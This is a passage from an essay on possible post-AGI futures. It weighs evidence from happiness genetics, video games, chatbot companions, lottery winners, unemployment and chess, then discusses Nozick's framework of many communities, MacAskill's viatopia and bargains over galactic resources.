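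The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the others, although people often cite it as proof that nothing makes a lasting difference. Participants also answered questions only once, so the study couldn't show how anyone's mood changed over time. Later research that tracked thousands of Germans for years found that people who became seriously disabled regained little of the satisfaction with life they had lost. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on how happy they felt was smaller and less certain.

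People adapt to changes in their circumstances, but not completely, so better circumstances can raise happiness more than Pearce allows. This weakens his argument that only biology can make people much happier, but it doesn't show that better circumstances alone could give anyone a life without bad days.

Twin studies provide the best evidence that people's usual moods differ partly for genetic reasons. In a 1996 study of several thousand middle-aged American twins, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen attributed about half of the differences in well-being at any one time to genes. Income, education and marriage each explained no more than about 3%. They put the genetic share near 80% for the part of well-being that stayed the same over several years, but they based this figure on a much smaller group tested twice. Later reviews of many twin studies give a lower estimate for well-being at one time,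 between 30% and 40%.

Pearce hopes to begin with a handful of genes. That is reasonable for pain, since a change in a single gene can abolish it. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of about 900 women having surgery for breast cancer, in which the 72 with two copies of a common *FAAH* variant were less sensitive to cold pain. Ordinary mood looks harder to change this way. In 2016 a search through the DNA of almost 300,000 people found only three places in the genome with a clear link to well-being, and a score combining all the variants predicted about 1% of the differences in well-being between people. Most of the genetic influence seems to come from a very large number of variants with tiny effects, which would be hard to edit one by one.

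Heritability also describes differences among people who already exist. Height is about 80% heritable, for example, but that is no reason to expect people ten metres tall. Parents who chose embryos for cheerfulness might get children as happy as the happiest people now alive, if they could identify the right embryos. Pearce wants people whose worst moments are better than anyone's best moments today, and twin studies can't show that this is possible.

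## What people do with virtual worlds, free time and superior machines

Pearce's future would need people unlike anyone alive today, but parts of the other designs already exist in weak forms. Millions of people spend their evenings in virtual worlds or talking to AI companions. Some people have money they didn't work for, and chess players have lived with machines that beat them since the 1990s. How these people live is partial evidence about life in a solved world, and it has an advantage over surveys about experience machines because it doesn't depend on people imagining a life they haven't lived.

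### A few hours a day in a virtual world

During the pandemic, Japanese shops ran short of games consoles and held lotteries to decide who could buy one. Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022*, treated the lotteries as a natural experiment. Chance decided who won, so winners and losers should have been alike on average, and any later difference in mood probably came from winning. They concluded from 97,602 survey responses that owning a console reduced distress and increased life satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations.

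The effects in that range differ greatly in importance. Hamamatsu University School of Medicine's *Video Gaming Improves Mental Well-Being, Landmark Study Finds* reports that the Nintendo Switch improved mental health by 0.60 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 73rd. Dolan (2024), in *A unique event in Japan gave scientists unprecedented insight*, puts the Switch's effect on distress at about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move the same person only to the 58th.

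The gap might arise because the team used several statistical methods. Suppose winners are 0.2 better off than losers on average, but winning changed whether a person owned a console in only a third of cases (an invented figure), because some winners never bought one and some losers found one elsewhere. The effect of owning a console is then 0.2 divided by a third, or 0.6. The random comparison also includes far fewer people than the headline number, since the university's flowchart for the Switch lottery covers 1,773.

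The result applies best to people who badly want a console and have little else to do. Lockdowns had ruled out many other activities, and Egami accepts that this may have made gaming look better than it would in normal times. He also told Dolan that the benefits levelled off after about three hours of play a day, far less time than someone living in a virtual world would spend there.

Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, studied whether existing players feel better or worse when they play more. Seven publishers supplied the recorded playing times of 38,935 players, who also reported their mood and life satisfaction up to three times, two weeks apart. An extra hour of play a day was associated with a rise in mood of about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale in the following two weeks, with a plausible range from −0.09 to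 0.16. Life satisfaction fell by 0.04 points on an 11-point scale. Both changes could easily have been due to chance. By this estimate, an average player would have to play about ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood.

*Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, found that people who played more of two particular games were slightly happier. Perhaps happier people had more time to play. The 2022 study compared each player with the same player two weeks earlier, which ruled out explanations based on lasting differences between people. It couldn't rule out something that changed during the six weeks, such as losing a job, which could give a player more free time and also make them less happy.

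The Japanese study gives stronger evidence of causation because a lottery decided who got the console. But the two studies don't really conflict, since getting a first console during a lockdown could help somebody a good deal even if a fourth hour on it does nothing. Vuorre and colleagues also studied people who had kept playing, and anyone whose life was wrecked by games may have quit long before the study began. At most 3% of the players whom publishers emailed took part, and those who did had typically been playing for 23 years.

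Vuorre and colleagues found that players' well-being was more closely related to their reasons for playing than to their hours. A one-point rise, on a seven-point scale, in how much people played for its own sake went with a 0.18-point rise in life satisfaction, while feeling pressured to play went with slightly lower well-being. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, similarly found that well-being was related to whether people thought their gaming time was worthwhile. They studied 703 American adults who had played 150 Nintendo games for more than 140,000 hours in total. Worthwhile play might make people happier, or happy people might just be more likely to see their hobbies as worthwhile.

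Averages can also obscure harm to some players. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, in which a person keeps playing despite serious damage to the rest of their life. Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated its prevalence at about 3%, or 2% in the studies with better sampling. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues (2017), using stricter American criteria, found rates between 0.3% and 1% in four countries. Even if 1% of players have the disorder, that is nearly thirty million people.

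This diagnosis is hard to apply in a civilisation of virtual worlds, because it depends on damage to school, work or relationships outside the game. Ruth spends every day in her harbour and has no job to neglect, so she could live there compulsively and still not meet the criteria. Psychiatrists would have to ask whether she still wanted to be doing it, or whether she was neglecting people in the virtual world.

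A small trial gives more direct evidence on whether a shared world does something that ordinary games don't. In a study published in 2007, Joshua Smyth randomly assigned 100 students to play one of four kinds of game for a month. Those assigned an online role-playing world played for longer than the others, slept worse and said it interfered more with their studies. They also enjoyed it more and made more new friends. The trial was too short to show whether the friendships lasted, and in a solved world people might not have studies for a game to interfere with.

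*Fun Theory in EverQuest*, written by a former player, describes what such friendships can be like. *EverQuest*, an online fantasy world that opened in 1999, limited groups to six players. Strangers who behaved decently and did their job belonged at once, and anyone could leave for another group, so freeloaders soon found themselves alone. A single death could wipe out hours of effort. The former player sometimes lost his sense of self while six people handled a hundred details with nobody really in charge. He mainly regrets playing a Necromancer, who can manage alone, instead of a Cleric, who is almost useless without a group.

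This fits Yudkowsky's rules for fun, which the player quotes throughout. He suspects he would feel the same about any game he had played that hard at that age. One person's nostalgia can't show that most people would thrive in such a world, but it does suggest that designers who make each inhabitant self-sufficient might remove what people would miss most. The economist Edward Castronova surveyed *EverQuest* players in 2001, and about a fifth of those who answered regarded its fairly crude virtual world as the place where they lived. The respondents were volunteers and presumably keener than most players.

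### Company from machines

People in a private universe would have mostly software for company, and researchers have studied the effects of brief daily contact with a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. On average, loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, but so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

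People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. But they decided for themselves how long to chat, and somebody whose month was going badly might have turned to the chatbot more. The random part of the design gives firmer but smaller findings. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, and people given a voice were slightly less lonely than those given text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. (Four of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.)

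Later trials used better comparisons. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. With 183 participants, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

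Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet people with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to have an AI companion in future. Their emotional health was no better than with the cold versions, and any benefit to their social health was at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

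Kirk and colleagues see this as wanting separating from liking, as it did in Berridge's rats. About 23% of participants came to like the AI less while wanting it more. But wanting was measured mainly by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, which is questionable because a person can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one. Much of the rise in wanting also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

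Only one of these trials compared a chatbot with a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers divided 296 first-year students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted another student, one texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, though Sam improved people's mood more than the journal did.

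Sam also expressed more empathy than the students did. But students were more caring towards each other than towards Sam, and the lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks conversations with Sam may have lacked the chance to give something back. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) points out more mundane differences that could explain the result: the student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, and a student can invite you to a party. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

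Longer studies have to be observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their characters tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. The combined association was tiny. Users whose involvement was one standard deviation higher had 0.17 units less in-person contact, and each unit of contact went with about 0.14 units more well-being, which implies a difference in well-being of about 0.02 units. All three measurements came from the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

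Another year-long survey, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, covered 2,149 people in four English-speaking countries, PsyPost reports. Folk told 404 Media that loneliness and social use of chatbots each seemed to increase the other, but warned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

These studies give no good reason to think that present chatbots cure loneliness, and only weak evidence that they worsen it. They are less informative about the companions in a private universe, who might be far better company and would be there all day. But Li's explanation would still apply if a companion needed nothing from Ruth. She could spend a century with characters who comforted her well and never have to comfort them. A companion with real feelings could need her, but then she would owe it much more than anybody owes Sam.

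### Money without work

Studies of lottery winners can test what happens when people suddenly need to earn less. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes leave Swedes more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. They surveyed more than 3,000 lottery players between five and twenty-two years after the draw, and compared winners with similar players who had won little or nothing. Life satisfaction rose by about 0.037 standard deviations for each $100,000 won, and the effect on mental health was smaller. This is strong evidence, because chance picked the winners and the follow-up was long. It also makes the largest figure for the Nintendo Switch, an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, hard to believe, since at the Swedish rate a gain that size would take a prize of about $1.6 million.

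Most winners kept working. In a related study, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won $500,000 earned about $5,500 less a year. Winners may have liked their jobs, or they may have known that $500,000 wouldn't last a lifetime. A solved world would remove the second reason, so we can't tell from the Swedish figures how many people would work if they never needed to.

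In the United States, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported that people who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and that their partners cut back by a similar amount. The largest share of the freed time went to leisure. In a companion paper, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement in mental health was gone by the second.

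On average, there was little sign that recipients used the money to retrain or find better jobs, as some people had hoped. That doesn't mean they wasted their freedom, since a single mother who works an hour less because she is tired may be using that hour well. Everyone in the trial also knew that the money would stop after three years, so anyone who gave up a job to write a novel would have needed another job afterwards. The trial is good evidence about how a modest, temporary income affects people with little money, but we can infer little from it about permanent abundance.

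Unemployed people have more free time than either group, and many are miserable. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had all day to read, but library loans fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also poor, and some were hungry, so their apathy doesn't show what free time does to people who have enough to eat.

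Later researchers have tried to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German men over several years and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain. This seems to show that people need work for more than money. However, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no work, but they were no longer expected to have any.

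Andrew Clark (2003) reached a similar conclusion from British data showing that unemployed people were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed. If shame causes much of the damage, that part of the damage should largely disappear in a world where nobody has a job. Neither study proves this, because the people observed also differed in other ways. But it is hard to explain why retirement would make people who were already out of work happier unless expectations matter a good deal.

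Unemployment also affects life satisfaction and mood differently. Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked Germans how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, and felt a little worse than employed people while doing the same things. But employed people spent much of the day at work, which they enjoyed less than almost anything else, so over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good. A hedonist might conclude that unemployment hadn't made these people's lives worse, but a desire theorist would say it had, because they wanted a job and didn't have one.

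An experiment in Bangladesh suggests that shame isn't the whole explanation. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly offered some of 745 Rohingya refugees paid work for about two months, and gave others the same money without requiring work. Work improved their mental well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers said they would continue for a while without pay. Few people in the camp had jobs, so idleness carried little shame there. But the refugees had lost their homes and had almost nothing else to do, so any activity would help them more than it would help someone with friends, hobbies and virtual worlds to explore. The experiment also didn't test whether an absorbing game would have helped them as much as work did.

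If people mainly get structure and company from a job, they may not need many hours of paid work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found in British data that about eight hours of paid work a week was associated with as large a mental health benefit as a full week. People who work short hours differ from full-time workers in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Bangladeshi experiment. It is still encouraging for anyone who thinks a choir or a town council could provide the structure and company of a job.

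### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and within about ten years the best players had no real chance against the best programs. A free program on a phone can now beat the world champion. People still play chess, so they must have reasons to play other than being the best at it.

Instead, far more people seem to be playing chess. Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and a pandemic and a popular television series brought in a lot of them, so the growth isn't evidence that the machines attracted players. But they clearly didn't put people off. Broadcasters now show a running computer evaluation of who is winning. Viewers can see when a player has gone wrong, usually before the player knows, which makes the games easier to follow. They still can't tell whether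 a tired grandmaster with two minutes left will find the right move, so the games hold some suspense.

The quality of professional Go play had been fairly level for decades, then rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found this by using a strong program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also tried more new moves, and the new moves were better. Part of the improvement is imitation, since professionals now memorise openings that programs recommend, and a program will naturally rate those moves highly. Still, professionals had something to learn from a superior machine and made the effort to learn it.

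Lee played on for more than three years before he retired in 2019, aged 36. He said he retired because of the machines, but he had also fallen out with Korea's association of professional players in 2016. He has since designed board games. Most of his rivals kept playing, perhaps because they cared less about being unbeatable or because they needed the prize money. Still, it would be presumptuous to tell Lee he was wrong to want to be the best.

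Machines have done more damage where the rules allow them. In top-level correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult programs, and nearly all their games now end in draws. In ordinary chess, players prepare so thoroughly with computers that some games consist largely of memorized moves. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years, has promoted a version that shuffles the pieces at the start, which makes preparation much less useful. Cheating is a constant worry online, where players can't see whether their opponent has a second screen.

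This is good evidence for Suits's central claim about games, that people can value overcoming an obstacle even though an easier way exists. Players have dealt with the machines by banning their help during games and by changing the obstacle when it stopped being interesting. The evidence also answers part of the worry about the climber who can whisper for rescue at any moment. For years, chess players have carried phones that can find better moves than they can, and most seem able to play without using them. But a bad position in chess isn't cold or frightening, so they have much less reason than the climber to ask for help.

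The evidence doesn't extend to activities that people valued for being useful. Nobody depended on chess players to win, so the players lost no usefulness when machines surpassed them, but a doctor or a novelist would. The evidence also doesn't show that games could be enough to fill a person's life. Nearly all of those hundred million members do something else for most of the day, and the few hundred who don't are professionals who play for a living and have an audience.

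### People who can still leave

Everyone in these studies could quit. By the time of the follow-up survey, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users had stopped using it. The *EverQuest* player left the game and started a blog, and took some pleasure in watching its readership grow. Because people tend to leave when they stop enjoying an activity, a survey of current players will make the game look better than it is. People in a solved world could still switch games, but they would have nowhere to go where they were needed.

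They would also have different neighbours. A lottery winner who stops working still has friends with jobs, and she can help them by collecting their children from school. Gamers often play to recover from work, and it isn't clear what play would be like for people with nothing to recover from. About the closest evidence is from people who played for three hours during a lockdown in Japan.

Some of these differences make the evidence too pessimistic about a solved world, where nobody would be poor and, if the German and British findings are right, nobody would be ashamed of having no job. Others make it too optimistic, because the happy retired people in these studies still help to bring up grandchildren and drive friends to hospital, and a machine might do both better. The evidence also comes entirely from people who grew up expecting to be useful. A child born in Ruth's harbour might miss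 usefulness less than those people would, never having had it, or might find it harder to learn to persevere at anything.

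## Keeping several designs open

Turning a galaxy into hedonium is irreversible, unlike playing a game, which people can stop when they tire of it. People still disagree about which design for the future is best, and perhaps always will, so a civilisation might do better not to choose one for everybody.

### Many communities under one protection

Nozick defends this idea at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine. He thinks people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for all of them, so his utopia is a framework in which people can found, join and leave many kinds of communities. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) quotes his slogan that "utopia will consist of utopias".

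A common authority protects everyone from force and fraud, and makes sure people can leave any community. Within those limits, a community can be as strict as its members like. Ruth could join a town that requires everyone to take mood-raising drugs, or one that bans any machine more capable than a calculator. Nozick wouldn't let a state impose either rule on a whole country, but he would let a town adopt it, because everyone there chose it and can go elsewhere.

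People can try communities and leave the bad ones, so nobody has to know in advance which are good. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for life after human-level AI, says that the right to leave replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of building structures in which different values can coexist.

A right to leave is of little use to someone who has nowhere to go. Ramsahoye points out that today's states restrict immigration and own most of the land, so a group that dislikes every existing society can't easily start another. Virtual worlds would help, because a new one needs computing power but no territory. Children are a harder case because they didn't choose the community they grow up in. Nozick accepts that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, even against their parents' wishes.

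### An enforcer nobody can leave

Suppose Ruth's town refuses to let her go. Her right to leave helps only if somebody stronger than the town can make it release her. That enforcer needs authority over every community, including those that reject it, because a town that could opt out could keep Ruth for ever. So a framework built on the right to leave depends on an institution whose authority nobody can opt out of.

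*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that this difficulty is probably not fatal, because liberal states already function despite it. A woman who leaves a strict church still has to obey the police who protect her from it. But police officers are people who can refuse orders, voters can replace the government that commands them, and she could emigrate.

Superior AI weakens these safeguards. If a superintelligence guards the town's gates, human police can't open them, so the enforcer needs a machine at least as powerful. That machine could trap everybody, so every community would live under the kind of domination that Sparrow objects to, even if its members could move around freely. Several enforcers could restrain one another, but if they disagreed about Ruth's case, she might be stuck.

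A community could also keep its members without locking them in. The survey notes that designers could build digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to decide what kinds of minds communities may create, which is a much greater power than ensuring that members can leave. It would also have to distinguish members who are content from members built to want to stay, and the tests of consent, endorsement and process can't do that reliably.

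Even without new kinds of minds, people would argue about what the enforcer should do. If a community teaches its children that everyone outside is damned, some people will say it has taken away the children's freedom to leave, and others will say that stopping the lessons would impose outsiders' values. Distance would eventually complicate exit too, because a community around another star may have changed by the time someone travelling there arrives.

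### Cultures that spread and cultures that close

The communities might not stay different even if the enforcer worked as intended. Ramsahoye classifies the possibilities by how well cultures preserve their own way of life and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their identity | Sealed enclaves that nobody can leave | Many cultures, with movement between them |
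| Cultures lose their identity | Stagnation, with old cultures decaying and no new ones forming | One culture everywhere |

Nozick's framework for utopia needs several cultures to survive. One culture could replace the others by conquest, or through a government using AI to write propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. This could also happen without anyone intending it, if some ideas spread more easily than others.

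Even if everyone gladly adopted the same utopia, Ramsahoye would consider it a loss, because other good ways of life would disappear. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says a liberal should object only if people converged under pressure. That seems right in principle, but pressure can be hard to identify, as with the ten neighbours who followed one another into virtual worlds.

Communities can defend themselves against takeover by another culture by filtering what members read and limiting who comes in. These defences can also trap the community's own members, a problem that Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's essay, calls the "symmetry problem". For example, a filter that keeps out propaganda also hides the alternatives from a teenager who might want to leave.

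Aggarwal's solution would be a selective defence, which might stop manipulation but let honest argument through. An AI might be able to provide this, but someone would have to tell it what counts as manipulation, and a town's elders have an interest in including every persuasive outsider's arguments. Ramsahoye's classification shows that "leave every community alone" isn't a stable rule, though it doesn't show how likely any of the four outcomes is. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent intervention against a regime that traps its people.

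### Why a pleasant future may fall short

Suppose the framework works, and everyone lives happily in a community they chose. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a future could still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one.

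They measure value by comparing gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and human extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. On their view, many futures that look wonderful are worth less than half as much as the best one. They add that a gamble can be the better prospect even if it would be wrong to take it with other people's lives.

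One reason to keep several designs open is that the value of a future may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and variety. In one toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the reported figures match a version with five factors. A future better than three-quarters of the others then scores about 0.034, which is only about 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile. This gap is so large because the factors are multiplied. If they were added instead, a future that did badly on one of them would lose at most a fifth of the possible total.

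Size is another reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the value it could. Many people will reply that a future needs only so much value, and that one flourishing solar system provides at least half of it.

But suppose bad things count separately and have a similar limit. Then a single solar system's worth of misery among all those galaxies would cancel out at least half the value of everything else. A future would not need to be large to be mostly great, but almost none of it could be miserable. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this, but it has another strange result. A million galaxies of misery, a million equally large galaxies of joy and one extra happy solar system would together count as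 a mostly great future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give good reasons not to assume that comfort and freedom are enough. Those reasons are less persuasive to someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go and doesn't mind if distant galaxies stay empty. And if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the best futures are such a small target that people will probably miss it, people might do better to aim for a very good future they can reach.

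In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. This comparison doesn't account for how easy either problem is to solve, and MacAskill admits that it is unclear how much anyone can do to make surviving futures better. He also thinks that committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake.

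### A place to decide from

His alternative is viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026) as an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

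MacAskill contrasts keeping several designs open with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations usually find their ideals appalling. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problem, then the next one. He thinks the protopian approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for example when people must decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

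Some things would be useful no matter what kind of future humanity eventually wanted. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. The list is provisional, and several items could conflict. For example, a government might reduce the risk of catastrophe by watching everyone, which would make open debate harder.

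In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill compared viatopia to the convention that wrote the United States constitution, because its members agreed on how to make decisions and left the outcomes open. He wants many people to share power in viatopia. He argues that someone with total power probably has mistaken values, and has no equals whose disagreement might correct them.

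### Who ends the waiting

One impatient group can end a period of waiting. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody breaks the agreement and starts converting distant galaxies, the agreement has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A powerful enforcer could improve those odds, but creating one would settle who holds power, one of the biggest questions, before the reflection had begun.

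*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that making the world safe enough for people to reflect would probably require irreversible decisions about world government, AI and space, which are among the decisions they were supposed to reflect on first. The survey's partial answer is that rules, such as those in constitutions, can be hard to change without being permanent. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, lists related proposals from MacAskill, including treaties that expire and a delay in using resources from space.

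It is also unclear who should decide that people have reflected enough. A fixed date would be arbitrary. A vote requiring a large majority would let a minority that liked the interim arrangements keep them forever. An AI could decide, but people would have to trust its judgment on the question they were unsure about. It seems better to decide one question at a time, starting with choices that people can reverse. That wouldn't help with hedonium or the creation of new kinds of minds, where even a first step may be permanent.

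Waiting does more harm on some questions than on others. A century's delay in finding a cure would be too long for anyone who is sick now, but distant galaxies will still be there. People in viatopia could work on cures now and leave the galaxies for later, since MacAskill counts abundance and technology among the things viatopia should provide.

People may also still disagree after long reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People may also refuse to follow conclusions they would reach only after a million years of thought. Forethought compares explaining such conclusions to people now with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. If people still disagree when the period of reflection ends,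 they will have to compromise.

### A bargain over resources

Forethought's example is a deal in which people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want, and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. Both sides could consider the result nearly perfect. Invented numbers can illustrate when such a deal works.

Suppose there are 10²⁰ units of resources and two groups own half each. The first wants rich human lives and values resources logarithmically, so its score is log₁₀ of the units it holds, and every tenfold increase adds one point. The second wants hedonium and values resources linearly, so its score is the number of units it holds. Now suppose the first group gets 1% of the total and the second gets the rest.

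| | First group's score | Second group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 19.7 | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1% and 99% | 18.0 | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Change | −1.7 | +4.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The second group nearly doubles its score. The first gives up 98% of its resources but keeps 18 of its 19.7 points. That is still a loss, and people with a secure claim to half of everything have no reason to accept a loss for nothing. They would need either a worse alternative or some compensation to agree.

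War could be worse for both groups than the deal. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and the loser keeps a single unit, which is worth 0 points to the first group. The first group's expected score from a war is then ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10, so it would much rather accept the deal's 18. The second group expects about 5 × 10¹⁹ from a war, so it also prefers the deal. But if the second group threatened war to get these terms, it would be extorting the first.

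A deal based on location is fairer. Suppose 10¹⁸ of the units are near Earth, and the first group values each of those as much as 1,000 distant ones. An equal split of both kinds gives the first group the equivalent of about 5.5 × 10²⁰ distant units, or 20.74 points. If it takes all the nearby units and no distant ones, it still has 1% of the total but scores 21, a gain of 0.26 points, and the second group still nearly doubles its score. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a similar proposal called "stratified utopia", in which recognisably human life keeps the region around Earth and stranger projects get the regions beyond.

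Real people may care about extra resources more than the first group does. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, although another million dollars would hardly improve their lives. Some people might also want a bigger galactic monument than their neighbour's, just as the two billionaires each wanted the largest yacht.

### Where the bargain breaks down

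In the simple version of the deal, the first group gives up 1.7 points, and the only thing created in return is more hedonium. Its members might accept that loss for the sake of the pleasure if they thought hedonium was good. If they think it is worthless, they should refuse unless location or the danger of war gives them another reason to agree.

The disagreement is sharper if they want as many rich human lives as possible, wherever those lives are. Their values are then linear too, and any resources turned into hedonium can't support human lives. Forethought expects little gain from trade between two linear views unless the same resources can serve both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could perhaps create beings with both. Hedonium rules out that kind of compromise because it omits everything except pleasure.

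Even a mild objection by the first group to hedonium existing at all would be enough to spoil the deal based on location, because that deal raises hedonium's share of all resources from 50% to 99%. If each additional 1% takes more than about 0.005 points from the first group, the extra 49% wipes out its gain of 0.26.

Suffering is a bigger problem for the deal. Suppose one unit in a million of the second group's share produces misery, because the hardware is faulty or somebody there enjoys cruelty. That is about 10¹⁴ units. If the first group deducts just a billionth of a point for each, it loses about 100,000 points, while all the good things it could ever have are worth about 21 points. An equal split with the same fault rate would be about half as bad, which is still terrible. People who count suffering this way can accept a deal only if it prevents misery everywhere, so they would need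 inspectors in every territory.

They might be able to get that protection through trade. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people who want to reduce suffering could benefit from trading with groups that have other aims. For example, they could give up some territory if the hedonium group agreed to inspections. But their willingness to make concessions would also invite threats to create dolorium. Forethought considers such threats a serious danger to moral trade in general, and isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably stopped them.

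Voting could also block the bargain. If most people find hedonium repulsive, they may ban it everywhere, even in galaxies they would never visit or miss. The minority who want it would then lose nearly everything they value to spare the majority a small annoyance. The majority might answer that its objection is moral, and that voting is the proper way to settle moral questions about public resources.

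Forethought points out that people whose main wants are easy to satisfy may accept a modest share while those wants are unmet. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources, which leaves less room for a deal. This is a reason to bargain early, and it conflicts with MacAskill's reasons for putting off permanent decisions.

Even a good bargain must still hold after the second group has used up its share, because that group always wants more and the first group's 1% is then all that is left to take. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts, which would protect the people living near Earth. But Brobin reports that MacAskill counts AI-enforced treaties of unlimited duration among the ways a civilisation could lock in its mistakes. If the people near Earth later discovered that hedonium felt nothing, an unbreakable contract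 would still oblige them to let the second group keep making it.
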